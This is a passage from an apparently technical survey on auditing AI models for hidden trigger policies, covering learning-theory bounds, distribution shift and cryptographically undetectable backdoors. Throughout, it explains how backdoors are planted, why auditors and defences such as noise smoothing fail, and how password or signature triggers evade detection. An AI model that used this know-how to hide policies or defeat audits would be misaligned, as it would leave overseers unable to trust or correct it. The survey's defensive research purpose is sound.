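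Testers for decision trees have similar gaps. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2021), in *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree*, give a tester that accepts trees of depth d and rejects rules that are far from every tree of depth d². With d = 10 and 100 features, the tester is not guaranteed to reject any rule, because a tree of depth 100 can express every rule over 100 features.

### Few queries do not imply fast computation

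An auditor may have enough answers to identify a rule but still be unable to write it in a short form. On the order of s log n random examples are enough to identify a decision tree with s leaves that approximates the model well, but the known method for finding the smallest such tree takes time exponential in n. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) prove in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that this task is NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve many problems that researchers believe have no fast method.

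The proof uses vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network such that every connection touches a chosen point. Koch and colleagues turn the network into a rule with one feature per point. The rule outputs 1 only when exactly two features are present and a connection joins their points. A tree can test the points of a cover first and output 0 if all of them are absent, because no connection can join the remaining points. A smaller cover therefore allows a smaller tree. For a padded version of the rule, the size of the smallest tree gives a rough estimate of the size of the smallest cover, and even estimating that is NP-hard.

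Extra queries cannot help, because anyone with the list of connections can work out every answer. The result holds even if the auditor already has the complete rule as a larger tree, and even if the smaller tree may err on a small constant share of inputs. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) extends the result to auditors who would accept a tree larger than the smallest by any constant factor, such as 2 or 100.

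Most of the auditor's tasks don't require the smallest tree. The weights from the Fourier method are enough to predict the model's answer to any input, and a short tree mainly makes the rule easier for people to read. Finding a tree is also much easier if the auditor only needs accuracy on uniform inputs. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Open Problem*, cite their own method for this, which takes time n^(O(log log n)), only slightly more than polynomial, and ask whether a polynomial method exists. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) reports that an auditor can also use membership queries to learn k-juntas over uniform inputs in time poly(n) · 2^(O(k)).

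In October 2026, OpenAI said its models had proved the exponential time hypothesis false (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). The hypothesis states that SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, requires exponential time. Koch and colleagues had argued in 2023 that even a subexponential method for finding the smallest decision tree was unlikely, because it would give a subexponential method for SAT. If the hypothesis is false, that argument is much weaker. The NP-hardness result would still rule out a polynomial-time method unless SAT has one too.

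The bounds on membership queries do not depend on any such hypothesis, because they place no limit on computing time. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of AI-generated results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles concerns learning trees, juntas or DNF with queries. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) proves new limits for juntas and trees, but for auditors who see only random examples and cannot choose their queries.

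## Auditing from random samples and approximate guarantees

Some auditors cannot choose the model's inputs and may have only a log of past conversations or a test set that someone else drew at random. An auditor can often use such samples to find a rule that predicts nearly all of the model's answers, but this rule may leave out the hidden policy.

### What a PAC guarantee allows

As defined earlier, a PAC learner's rule must, with probability at least 1 − δ, err on at most a share ε of inputs from the sampled distribution. Suppose the auditor has a list H of candidate rules that includes the true one, and outputs any candidate that fits all the samples. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, it is then enough to have

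m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

samples. The proof uses the union bound. A candidate that errs on more than a share ε of inputs fits all m samples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them fits is at most |H| × e^(−εm). For the m above, this equals δ.

A conjunction over 100 features can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰⁰ conjunctions. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives (109.9 + 3.0) / 0.01, or about 11,300 samples.

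Finding a conjunction that fits the samples is also fast. Leslie Valiant's elimination method starts with all 200 possible literals. No input can satisfy all of them because they contradict each other, so the starting rule labels every input safe. Whenever a sample triggers the policy, the auditor deletes every literal that the sample fails. In the running example, the first triggering sample leaves ten correct literals and 90 wrong ones, and each later one removes about half of the remaining wrong literals. After 12 triggering samples, the chance that any wrong literal remains is below 5%. With uniform inputs, this takes about 12,300 samples on average, compared with about 1,100 queries for an auditor who can choose inputs after finding the first triggering one. Until the wrong literals are gone, the rule is too narrow, so its only errors are triggering inputs that it labels safe.

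The guarantee requires much less than this. With ε = 1%, the rule "always safe" meets the guarantee in the running example, so an auditor could succeed without looking at any samples. The elimination method would usually do better, because 11,300 samples contain about 11 triggering inputs, which is enough to recover the full rule about three times in four. But if the trigger has 20 literals, the samples contain no triggering input about 99% of the time, and the method outputs "always safe".

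A rule can also meet the criterion by being too broad. *Testable Testing* (2026) notes that when inputs are uniformly random, cutting a long decision list or conjunction to its first log₂(2/ε) steps changes at most a fraction ε/2 of its answers. With ε = 1%, that is eight steps, so an auditor could report only eight literals of a 20-literal trigger. That rule would flag 1 in 256 inputs, nearly all of them harmless.

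To rule out "always safe", the auditor has to set ε below the trigger density. The formula then gives about 116,000 samples for ten literals and 118 million for 20, so the sample count again includes the factor 2ᵏ. But an auditor who knows k then gets an exact answer. Any two different conjunctions of k literals disagree on at least a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of uniform inputs, so a k-literal rule with a smaller error must be the true one.

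### Random samples in place of equivalence queries

Angluin's substitute for equivalence queries checks a proposed rule on random samples, and it has the same weakness. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes q samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^q.

A learning method may propose several rules before one passes, so the auditor has to limit the total chance of accepting a bad one. The auditor can allow a chance of δ/2 on the first proposal, δ/4 on the second, and so on, which adds up to less than δ. The i-th test then needs (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) / ε samples. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 369 samples for the first proposal and 577 for the fourth. If the first proposal is "always safe", 369 uniform samples contain no counterexample about 70% of the time in the running example, in which case the auditor accepts the proposal and the PAC guarantee still holds.

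Angluin uses a trigger that only one input meets to show how large the gap between exact and approximate learning can be. Exact learning takes 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case, but the number of samples for PAC learning grows only linearly with n. If a sample triggers the policy, the auditor names that input as the trigger. Otherwise, the auditor names any input that has not appeared. With enough samples, every input with probability above ε/2 has very likely appeared. The true trigger and the named one then each have probability at most ε/2, so the total error is at most ε even if the auditor named the wrong input. For 100 features and the same ε and δ, a union bound gives about 14,500 samples.

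### What a clean test supports

An auditor who sees no failures can still bound how often the model fails without assuming anything about the form of the trigger. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, m independent samples contain no failure with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. This equals 5% when p is about ln(20)/m, or roughly 3/m. An auditor who sees no failures in m samples can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/m. Srivastava uses the same calculation to find the required sample size, and reports that at a trigger density of 1 in 1,000, an auditor needs 2,996 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger.

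| Clean samples | Bound on the failure rate | Unsafe answers it allows per million | Longest trigger it rules out under uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 6 literals |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 literals |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 13 literals |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | 19 literals |

The 95% is the test's chance of catching a model that fails on 0.1% of inputs, not the chance that a model that passes has a lower failure rate. If a regulator tests 100 models that all fail on 0.1% of inputs, using 3,000 random samples for each, about five will pass without a failure.

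The bound also requires independent samples and a reliable way to detect failures. If 3,000 prompts come from 100 templates, and the template decides whether a prompt meets the trigger, the test has only 100 independent samples and the bound is 3%. If the grader detects two thirds of unsafe answers, as Wang and Mannby's general-purpose scanner did, the bound rises to 4.5/m.

### Why parities are harder to learn than conjunctions

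An auditor with random samples struggles to find a rare conjunction mainly because too few inputs trigger it. Some other juntas are triggered often, but it is hard to work out which features matter. According to *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008), learning a k-junta takes on the order of k log n + 2ᵏ random samples, or roughly 1,100 in the running example. The simplest way to use these samples is to check every set of ten features, but there are 1.7 × 10¹³ such sets, and the search time grows roughly like nᵏ.

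An auditor can avoid this search when the policy is a conjunction, because each feature can be identified separately. Every triggering sample has the required value on that feature, while irrelevant features vary. The features of a parity cannot be identified this way. Suppose a model is unsafe whenever an odd number of ten particular features are present. It is unsafe on half of all uniform inputs, so an auditor needs only a few samples to find unsafe behavior. But even an auditor who knows nine of the ten features cannot predict an answer better than chance, because the tenth can always reverse it.

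Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio (2003) point out in *Learning Juntas* that this defeats any method that uses only averages over the samples, such as how often the model is unsafe when a certain feature is present. Such a method needs at least C(n,k) × τ² averages, where τ is the error allowed in each. In the running example, that is about 1.7 billion averages if each is accurate to within one percentage point.

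A rare trigger can include a parity. For example, a policy might fire when five literals hold and an odd number of features from a set of ten others are present. An auditor could find the five literals from random samples and see that the model misbehaves on half the inputs that meet them, but the parity would look like randomness in the model's answers.

If the rule is a pure parity and every answer is correct, the auditor can find it by solving linear equations instead of estimating averages. Each sample gives one equation, and the unknowns are whether each feature belongs to the parity. For 100 features, slightly more than 100 samples are usually enough.

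Mossel and colleagues extended this idea to all juntas under uniform inputs. Their algorithm first looks for a small set of features whose parity has a nonzero weight, as in the Fourier method, because every feature in such a set is relevant. For k = 10, the auditor only needs to check the sets of up to six features, of which there are about 1.3 billion. If all their weights are zero, the rule must be a parity of conjunctions with at most three features each. The auditor can then treat each possible conjunction as a new feature and solve linear equations with about 167,000 unknowns. After finding one relevant feature, the auditor splits the samples by its value and repeats the search in each group.

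In general, the algorithm takes about n^(0.7k) time. Gregory Valiant later reduced this to about n^(0.6k), which is still the fastest known time for uniform inputs. For arbitrary distributions, no known method is much faster than checking every set. With membership queries, by contrast, the time is polynomial in n and 2ᵏ.

Noise makes parities much harder to learn, because some of the equations are then false and the auditor doesn't know which. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) cites a method by Valiant that learns k-juntas from noisy uniform samples in time about n^(0.8k). Conjunctions remain easy to learn when each answer is wrong at random with the same probability below one half, but they too become hard if the errors can follow any pattern. *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (Chen, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gives an improved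 method for that case, which takes time roughly 2^(n^(1/3)).

Real data can be easier to learn from than uniform data. Mossel and colleagues prove that if features appear independently, k-juntas are learnable in time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ for almost every choice of the features' frequencies. For example, if each of the ten features in a parity appears in one input out of ten, the model is unsafe on 57% of inputs that contain any particular one of these features and on 43% of inputs that don't. This difference lets an auditor find the features one at a time. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) describes another easier case, in which the samples are successive steps of a random walk, so each input is similar to the one before. Comparing consecutive inputs gives an auditor some of the information that flipping features would.

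### Decision trees from random samples

The fastest known method for learning decision trees from random samples under any distribution dates from 1989. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler measured a tree's complexity by its rank. A leaf has rank 0. If a test's two branches have different ranks, the test has the higher rank, and if the ranks are equal, it has that rank plus one. A conjunction has rank 1 no matter how many literals it has, because one branch of every test is a leaf. The medical tree in the previous section, with one trigger for nurses and another for everyone else, has rank 2.

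For a tree of rank r over n features, their method takes on the order of m(n + 1)²ʳ steps on m samples. With 100 features, that is about 10,000 steps per sample for a conjunction (rank 1) and 100 million for the medical tree (rank 2). A full tree of depth 10 has rank 10 and takes about 10⁴⁰ steps per sample. A tree with s leaves has rank at most log₂ s, so the time is n^(O(log s)).

Uniform inputs may make the task easier. Trees of polynomial size can be learned in polynomial time on uniform inputs with membership queries, but Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) write in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that, as far as they know, nobody has shown whether this is possible from uniform samples alone. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) analyses a simpler method that builds the tree from the top down, one test at a time. Its time bound covers any distribution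 with independent features and also grows faster than any polynomial in the number of leaves.

Vardi gives evidence that large improvements are impossible for arbitrary distributions. The proof starts from an encryption scheme whose security depends on how hard it is to solve linear equations with small errors. Anyone with the public key can produce unlimited labelled examples by encrypting random bits. The rule behind the labels is decryption with the secret key, so a learner that predicted new labels would break the encryption. Vardi expands each encrypted message into long tables so that decryption reads only a few entries, which makes the rule a junta. If solving these equations requires exponential time, then learning juntas of log n features takes nearly as long as it does with the best known methods. The same limit applies to trees with n leaves. The proof doesn't cover uniform inputs,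 which Vardi lists as an open question.

### When deployment differs from testing

All these guarantees apply only to the distribution that produced the samples. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* illustrates this limit with an animal that has learned which savannah plants are good to eat and then finds itself in a rainforest.

Srivastava turns this into a lower bound on a passive auditor's error in estimating the model's average loss in deployment. A passive auditor only draws random test inputs. In Srivastava's formulas, which the rest of this section uses, ε is the trigger density in testing, δ is the smallest density it may have in deployment, and L is the extra loss from a triggering input, on a scale from 0 to 1.

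The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same answers except on triggering inputs. Their average losses in deployment differ by at least δL. Suppose a coin toss decides which model the auditor receives. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the m test inputs meets the trigger, and the two models' answers are identical. The auditor can then do no better than guess, so the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two losses at least half the time. Each time it does, it is off by at least δL/2. The average error is therefore at least

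(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ,

and for at least one of the two models, the expected error is this large.

The argument can give a bound twice as large. When the answers are identical, the auditor makes the same estimate for both models. Its errors on the two models then add up to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2.

In the earlier example, the trigger requires ten features, each of which appears in one request in ten during testing and nine in ten after deployment, so ε is one in ten billion and δ is about 35%. If L = 1 and the auditor runs a million random tests, (1 − ε)ᵐ is 0.9999, so Srivastava's bound is an error of 8.7 percentage points and the doubled version is 17.4. The tests will almost certainly find no failures, and the 3/m rule will correctly bound the failure rate on test inputs at three in a million, but the model will fail on about 35% of requests in deployment.

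Each feature became only nine times as common, but the conjunction of all ten became about 3.5 billion times as common. Smaller shifts also have a large effect. If each feature goes from 50% to 70% of requests, the trigger density rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 35. A clean test of m samples is still useful if the auditor knows that no input is more than c times as common in deployment as in testing, because the failure rate in deployment is then at most 3c/m. With 3,000 clean samples and c = 10, that bound is 1%.

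The passive bound depends on the auditor drawing inputs only from the test distribution. In this example, an auditor who could choose inputs would find the policy with one query that contained all the features.

### What the adaptive bound adds

Srivastava also proves a bound for adaptive auditors. Here, the trigger depends on a hash function, which assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and the policy fires when this number is below ε. Srivastava draws the function at random from a family in which any m inputs receive independent numbers. Earlier answers therefore give no hint about where to look next, and each new query has probability ε of triggering the policy, however the auditor chooses it. The chance that any of m queries does so is at most mε. This leads to an error of at least

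(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound has ε where the passive bound has δ, so it is far smaller when triggers are rare. With ε = 1/1,024, L = 1 and 100 queries, it is about 0.02 percentage points. An auditor who made no queries and reported that the model was safe would be off by only about 0.1 percentage points on average. The proof also assumes that deployment involves many more distinct inputs than the auditor can submit, because otherwise the auditor could test them all.

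As Srivastava notes, a random hash trigger can be rare in testing and common in deployment only by luck. Every input has the same probability ε of being a trigger, so the expected density of triggers is ε under any distribution that doesn't depend on the hash function. With ε = 1/1,024, the chance that the density in deployment reaches 35% is at most 0.3%.

This weakens the paper's main claim, that no black-box auditor can reliably estimate deployment risk when a test is expected to contain few or no triggering inputs. The passive bound supports the claim for auditors who sample from the wrong distribution, but the adaptive bound shows only that an auditor may be unable to measure a very small risk precisely.

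Srivastava gets a large error for adaptive auditors by using a cryptographic construction in which the deployment side holds a secret that lets it produce triggering inputs, and concludes that the large gap depends on limits to the auditor's computing power. But an ordinary password is enough against an auditor with black-box access and a limited number of queries. Suppose an attacker picks a random pattern on 20 features, and one customer's software adds this pattern to every request. An auditor who submits 10,000 chosen queries has at most about a 1% chance of finding it, even with unlimited computing power. If the search fails, the auditor cannot tell whether the model will fail on none of that customer's requests or all of them, so the average error is at least 49 percentage points.

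The password works because the deployment inputs depend on the trigger, which the auditor does not know. In Srivastava's example of a self-driving car sold in a snowy region, the snow is not secret. An auditor can add snow to the tests, or can find the problem without thinking of snow by sampling from the region where the car will drive.

With independent samples from deployment, the 3/m rule applies directly to the inputs users send. Srivastava's separate result on probing a model's internals also assumes such samples. But an auditor may not be able to collect them until the model is in use, and the distribution can change afterwards. Sampling from all users together can also miss a policy aimed at a few of them. If one request in a million comes from the customer with the password, the auditor needs about 3 million random requests for a 95% chance of including at least one from that customer.

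## Backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect

The bounds so far limit what an auditor can learn from a given number of answers. An auditor with a copy of the weights can run as many queries as time allows, so a trigger of 20 literals is easy to find. An attacker can use cryptography to build stronger triggers. Depending on the method, even an auditor with the model's full description may be unable to find a triggering input, or to tell the altered model from a clean one, because either task would require solving a problem that researchers believe takes far too long to compute.

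### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the threat with a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. This backdoor differs from a conjunction because every application has a triggering version close to it, which the company can compute with the key.

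The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two training procedures. One is honest. The other produces an altered model and a key. An auditor examines a model from one of them and gives a verdict. The auditor's advantage is

|P("altered" when the model is altered) − P("altered" when the model is clean)|.

An auditor who guesses has an advantage of zero. Wang and Mannby's AI auditor had an advantage of 0.1, because it flagged the clean model almost as often as the altered one.

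A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient auditor has a negligible advantage. An auditor is efficient if its running time is polynomial in a security parameter λ, which is roughly the length of the key. An advantage is negligible if, for every fixed c, it eventually falls below 1/λᶜ as λ grows. An attacker can therefore make the advantage tiny by choosing a long enough key.

A backdoor can be undetectable to auditors who can only query the model (black-box undetectability) or to auditors who have the complete model, including its weights (white-box undetectability). White-box undetectability is the stronger property, because an auditor with the weights can compute the model's answer to any query.

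A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggering inputs barely improves an observer's chance of producing a new triggering input, compared with having the altered model alone. The observer can ask the key holder to turn many inputs into triggering ones. The comparison with having the model alone is needed because small changes to an input can fool many models that have no backdoor.

All these definitions concern auditors who examine a whole model. Christiano and colleagues instead study how to judge whether a given input triggers a backdoor, partly because undetectable backdoors exist.

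### Why black-box detection would require a forged signature

In a digital signature scheme, the signer uses a secret key to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a public verification key. The scheme is secure if nobody without the secret key can efficiently produce a new valid signature, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can give any model a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The attacker controls the output when the signature is valid, and otherwise the model answers exactly as the clean one would.

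The proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also forge signatures. Suppose an efficient auditor has an advantage of α. A forger who has only the verification key could then use the auditor as follows:

1. Build the altered model, which needs only the verification key.
2. Run the auditor on it and answer each query.
3. Check every query for a valid signature, and output the first one found.

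The clean and altered models give identical answers until a query contains a valid signature. The auditor's advantage is therefore at most the probability that some query contains one, which is also the forger's chance of success. That chance is negligible because the signature scheme is secure, so α is negligible too. The proof of the bound for conjunctions is similar, but the chance of a hit in q queries is at most q/2ᵏ, and the proof needs no assumption about computing power.

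The forger could also give the auditor the whole altered model, since it doesn't contain the secret key. Even an auditor who reads every weight cannot efficiently find an input on which the two models differ. However, this auditor may notice the signature check, which the construction does not hide. The auditor can then show that a backdoor exists but cannot trigger it.

Non-replicability follows in the same way, because a new triggering input would contain a forged signature. The theorem assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers can build a secure signature scheme from any such function.

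### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The white-box theorem applies to random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The method produces a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers from a bell curve. Each hidden unit takes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. Training sets only the final weights, which combine the hidden units' outputs into a yes or no.

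The attacker follows this procedure on the customer's own data and changes only the source of the random numbers. The replacement numbers look like draws from a bell curve, but they contain a regular pattern along one secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction reverses the sign of nearly every hidden unit's output, which flips the final answer.

The proof is again a reduction. Suppose an auditor could distinguish the altered networks from clean ones. Someone with a batch of numbers that might be ordinary or patterned could use them as the first layer, complete the training and show the network to the auditor. The network would be altered only if the numbers were patterned, so the auditor's verdict would reveal whether they were.

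Joan Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that recognising such patterns is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of these problems is to estimate the shortest distance between two points of the grid. The theorem assumes that at least one of two such problems is too hard for a quantum computer to solve in polynomial time. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It assumes that it is hard to detect a group of nodes, all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph.

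These backdoors remain undetectable even if the auditor also sees the training data and the random numbers. But they are easy to replicate. The attacker triggers the cosine version by adding the key to an input, so anyone who sees the input before and after can subtract one from the other to get the key.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work better than the attacker's. This doesn't help with detection, because the search must work about equally well on altered and clean networks. Otherwise, an auditor could use it to tell them apart, which the theorem rules out.

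The theorem also affects tests of robustness. Suppose an honest training procedure produced only robust models, meaning that no small change to an input could fool them. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a model, some small change to any input would fool the backdoored model, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one.

### How these backdoors compare with conjunctions

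| | Conjunction of k literals | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle for the auditor | about 2ᵏ queries | forging a signature | recognising a pattern in random numbers |
| What the full description adds | at least unlimited private queries | possibly signs of the check, but no triggering input | no efficient way to detect the backdoor |
| What one triggering input reveals | the full rule, after at most n more queries | that the backdoor exists | the key, if the original input is also known |

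When the trigger is a conjunction of k literals, the auditor lacks answers from the model, but for small k it can collect enough of them quickly. For 20 literals, the search takes 80 minutes at 1,000 queries a second. When the trigger is a valid digital signature, the auditor has all the information in principle, because the verification key determines which signatures are valid, but it has no feasible way to compute a valid signature. Common signature schemes are designed so that the best known forgery takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is about 11 trillion years at a billion billion steps a second.

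Unlimited computing power therefore wouldn't help a black-box auditor find a conjunction with fewer queries. But it would let an auditor who has the weights of a model with a signature backdoor find a valid signature without querying the model, then trigger the backdoor with a single query.

A recorded incident also helps the auditor much less with a signature backdoor than with a simple trigger. If the trigger is a conjunction over 100 features, the auditor can recover the whole rule by flipping each feature of one triggering input in turn. With a signature backdoor, changing any part of the signed message or the signature almost certainly makes the signature invalid and restores normal behaviour. The auditor learns that this exact input works but still cannot produce another triggering input.

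These theorems depend on unproven assumptions and rule out only polynomial-time methods of breaking the cryptography. A slower method might still be fast enough to break short keys, and the attacker would then need longer ones.

### Which models the theorems cover

The theorems prove that such models exist if the assumptions hold, but they don't show that any trained language model contains such a backdoor. In the signature version, the attacker builds the signature check directly into the network because ordinary training would not produce it. The white-box version applies to particular training procedures whose honest weights come from a known random distribution that the attacker can imitate. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that a pre-trained model's weights have no such known distribution.

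Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the random-feature backdoors can be made to survive further training. Signature backdoors usually would, because ordinary training data contain no valid signatures, so changing the signature check would not improve the model's performance on them.

Many attackers install backdoors by poisoning the training data with examples labelled according to a secret rule. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who relies only on such labels cannot install a rule that is infeasible to reconstruct from examples. A training procedure that picks up the rule from labelled examples is itself a learning algorithm for that rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and obtain the rule too.

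Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depend on a secret key, one learnable and one based on a hard cryptographic problem. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together for the learnable rule, but both stayed at chance for the cryptographic one.

Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggering inputs, so it doesn't lower the 2ᵏ bound for an auditor who has none. An attacker can teach a model a 40-literal conjunction by supplying plenty of triggering examples, if the model can learn a rule that long, but an auditor without any such examples still needs about 5 trillion random queries to find one.

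Later work extends the white-box results to other models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes backdoors that are white-box undetectable and non-replicable, for models whose training ends with obfuscation. Obfuscation is a cryptographic rewriting that hides how a program works. Bogdanov and colleagues note that models without a backdoor must be obfuscated too, and that the method is far from practical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the ReLU approach to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers.

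The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues covers a class of deep networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses n input values into a smaller number m. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n) in telling a backdoored network from a clean one, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For m = 100 and n = 1 million, this is 1%. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Such pairs of inputs also exist in clean networks of this kind, so finding one does not show that a network was tampered with. If the lattice assumptions hold, only the attacker can produce these pairs efficiently.

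### Verifying the training

If auditors cannot recognise a backdoor in the finished model, they can try to verify how the developer trained it. Cryptographic proof systems let a developer prove that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. This would rule out an added signature check. But the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because a developer can plant a random-feature backdoor by changing only those numbers. The customer could supply them, the developer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

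Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the customer must be able to specify the whole procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the method much harder to apply when the customer is paying for the company's expertise as well as its computers. Verification also doesn't help if the agreed data are already poisoned.

### Adding noise to the input

A defender can also add random noise to many copies of an input, run the model on each, and average the outputs. If a backdoor depends on a small, precise change to the input, the noise should disrupt it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for models with outputs between −1 and 1, moving the input by a distance r changes the average output by at most 3.84 r/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value.

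When σ = 20, the output can change by at most 0.19 if r = 1. If r = 20, the limit rises to 3.84, which is no restriction because the outputs span a range of only 2. The defender therefore needs to know roughly how large the attacker's changes can be, and an attacker who knows σ can plan for larger ones. More noise also makes the model less accurate. Doubling σ halves the limit on the attacker's influence but doubles the bound on the added error. Each answer also takes more computation, because estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes up to about 1,060 runs of the model.

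The bound on the added error assumes that the correct answer changes gradually with the input, which is often false for text. In a medical request, changing "adult" to "child" should change the recommended dose.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another way for the attacker to defeat noise. The attacker can corrupt the model's answers on the whole region around a chosen input, so that noisy copies of that input get bad answers too. If the region is small enough, the model's overall accuracy barely changes.

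### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their approach to hand washing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their example is a program that does arithmetic modulo some large number but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this 101 times with new values of u and taking the majority gives the correct answer about 99% of the time, without the user having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

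For machine learning, the cleaned model must be almost the same whichever accurate model the defender started from, so that an attacker gains nothing by choosing a malicious model among the accurate ones. The method must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could just train one.

One of their methods uses the Fourier weights described earlier. Suppose inputs are uniform and the correct answers, written as +1 and −1, follow a decision tree of depth d. Every nonzero weight of that tree then has size at least τ = 2^(1−d). The defender queries the suspect model to find the parities with large weights, then replaces the model's values for those weights with estimates from trusted labelled data.

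This works because an accurate model cannot have weights far from the correct ones. If the suspect model is wrong on at most a fraction (τ/12)² of inputs, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the true value. Parities that belong on the list then have weights of at least 2τ/3, and all others have weights of at most τ/3. The attacker therefore cannot change which parities the defender finds, and the new weights come from data the attacker doesn't control.

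The guarantee requires the suspect model to err on at most about 1 in 2,300 inputs for a tree of depth 3, and 1 in 38 million for depth 10. At depth 10, the guarantee covers a single conjunction only if it has at least 26 literals, even if the model makes no other errors. By the 3/m rule, confirming this accuracy takes about 6,900 trusted examples for depth 3 and 113 million for depth 10, and the model must make no errors on them.

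For tasks where the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input, another method uses fewer queries and cleans one answer at a time. It queries the model at points on a line through the input, extrapolates from them to the input, and takes the median over many repeats. Each point on its own is a uniformly random input, so corrupting the region around the chosen input doesn't help the attacker. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many values each input contains, but the method magnifies errors. With 100 input values, the basic version guarantees a cleaned answer accurate to within 1 only if nearly all the model's answers are accurate to within 0.0005.

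Both methods depend on the correct answers having a known kind of structure, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some such assumption is necessary. If the correct answers followed no pattern, knowing the answer to one input would not help predict any other, and querying the suspect model would be no better than collecting trusted labels. The correct answers to the questions people ask a language model are not known to follow a shallow tree, a linear function or a low-degree polynomial, so these guarantees do not currently extend to language models.

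## What access to a model's internals changes

An attacker can use cryptography to make a model's weights nearly useless for finding the inputs that trigger a hidden policy. A trigger that is a plain conjunction of conditions has no such protection, so an auditor who can look inside the model may be able to skip most of the search. How much the auditor can skip depends on what they learn from the internals.

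### Which inside information lowers the count

The table gives the number of queries needed for a 99% chance of finding a triggering input when the trigger has 20 literals over 100 features.

| What the auditor knows | Queries |
|---|---|
| only the list of 100 features | about 4.8 million |
| which 20 features matter | about 1.04 million |
| ten of the 20 literals | about 4,700 |
| ten of the literals, and which other ten features matter | about 1,000 |
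| the value that each of the 100 features must have if the trigger uses it | 1 |

Knowing which 20 features matter reduces the number of queries less than fivefold, because the auditor must still find the one correct pattern among 2²⁰, or about a million. This is a small reduction for so much information. There are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 features from 100, so identifying the right set would take at least 69 yes-or-no answers.

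Knowing the values the trigger requires shortens the search much more. Each known value halves the number of patterns left, so knowing ten reduces the number from 2²⁰ to 2¹⁰. The auditor may not need to know which features matter. In the last row, the auditor sets each of the 100 features to the value the trigger would require if it used that feature, which sets off the policy on the first query. An input with every feature present also sets off the policy if the trigger doesn't require any feature to be absent.

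If someone planted the policy with training examples, an auditor who can read the training data may find an example that triggers it. A single triggering example supplies all 20 values together, so the auditor then needs at most 100 more queries to recover the rule, the same as after a recorded incident. Access to the data can therefore help more than access to the weights.

### Internal values that rise with each satisfied literal

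If a model's answers revealed how many of the rule's literals an input satisfied, an auditor could recover the whole rule in about 101 queries. The answers of a strict conjunction don't reveal this number, but the network may compute it as an intermediate step.

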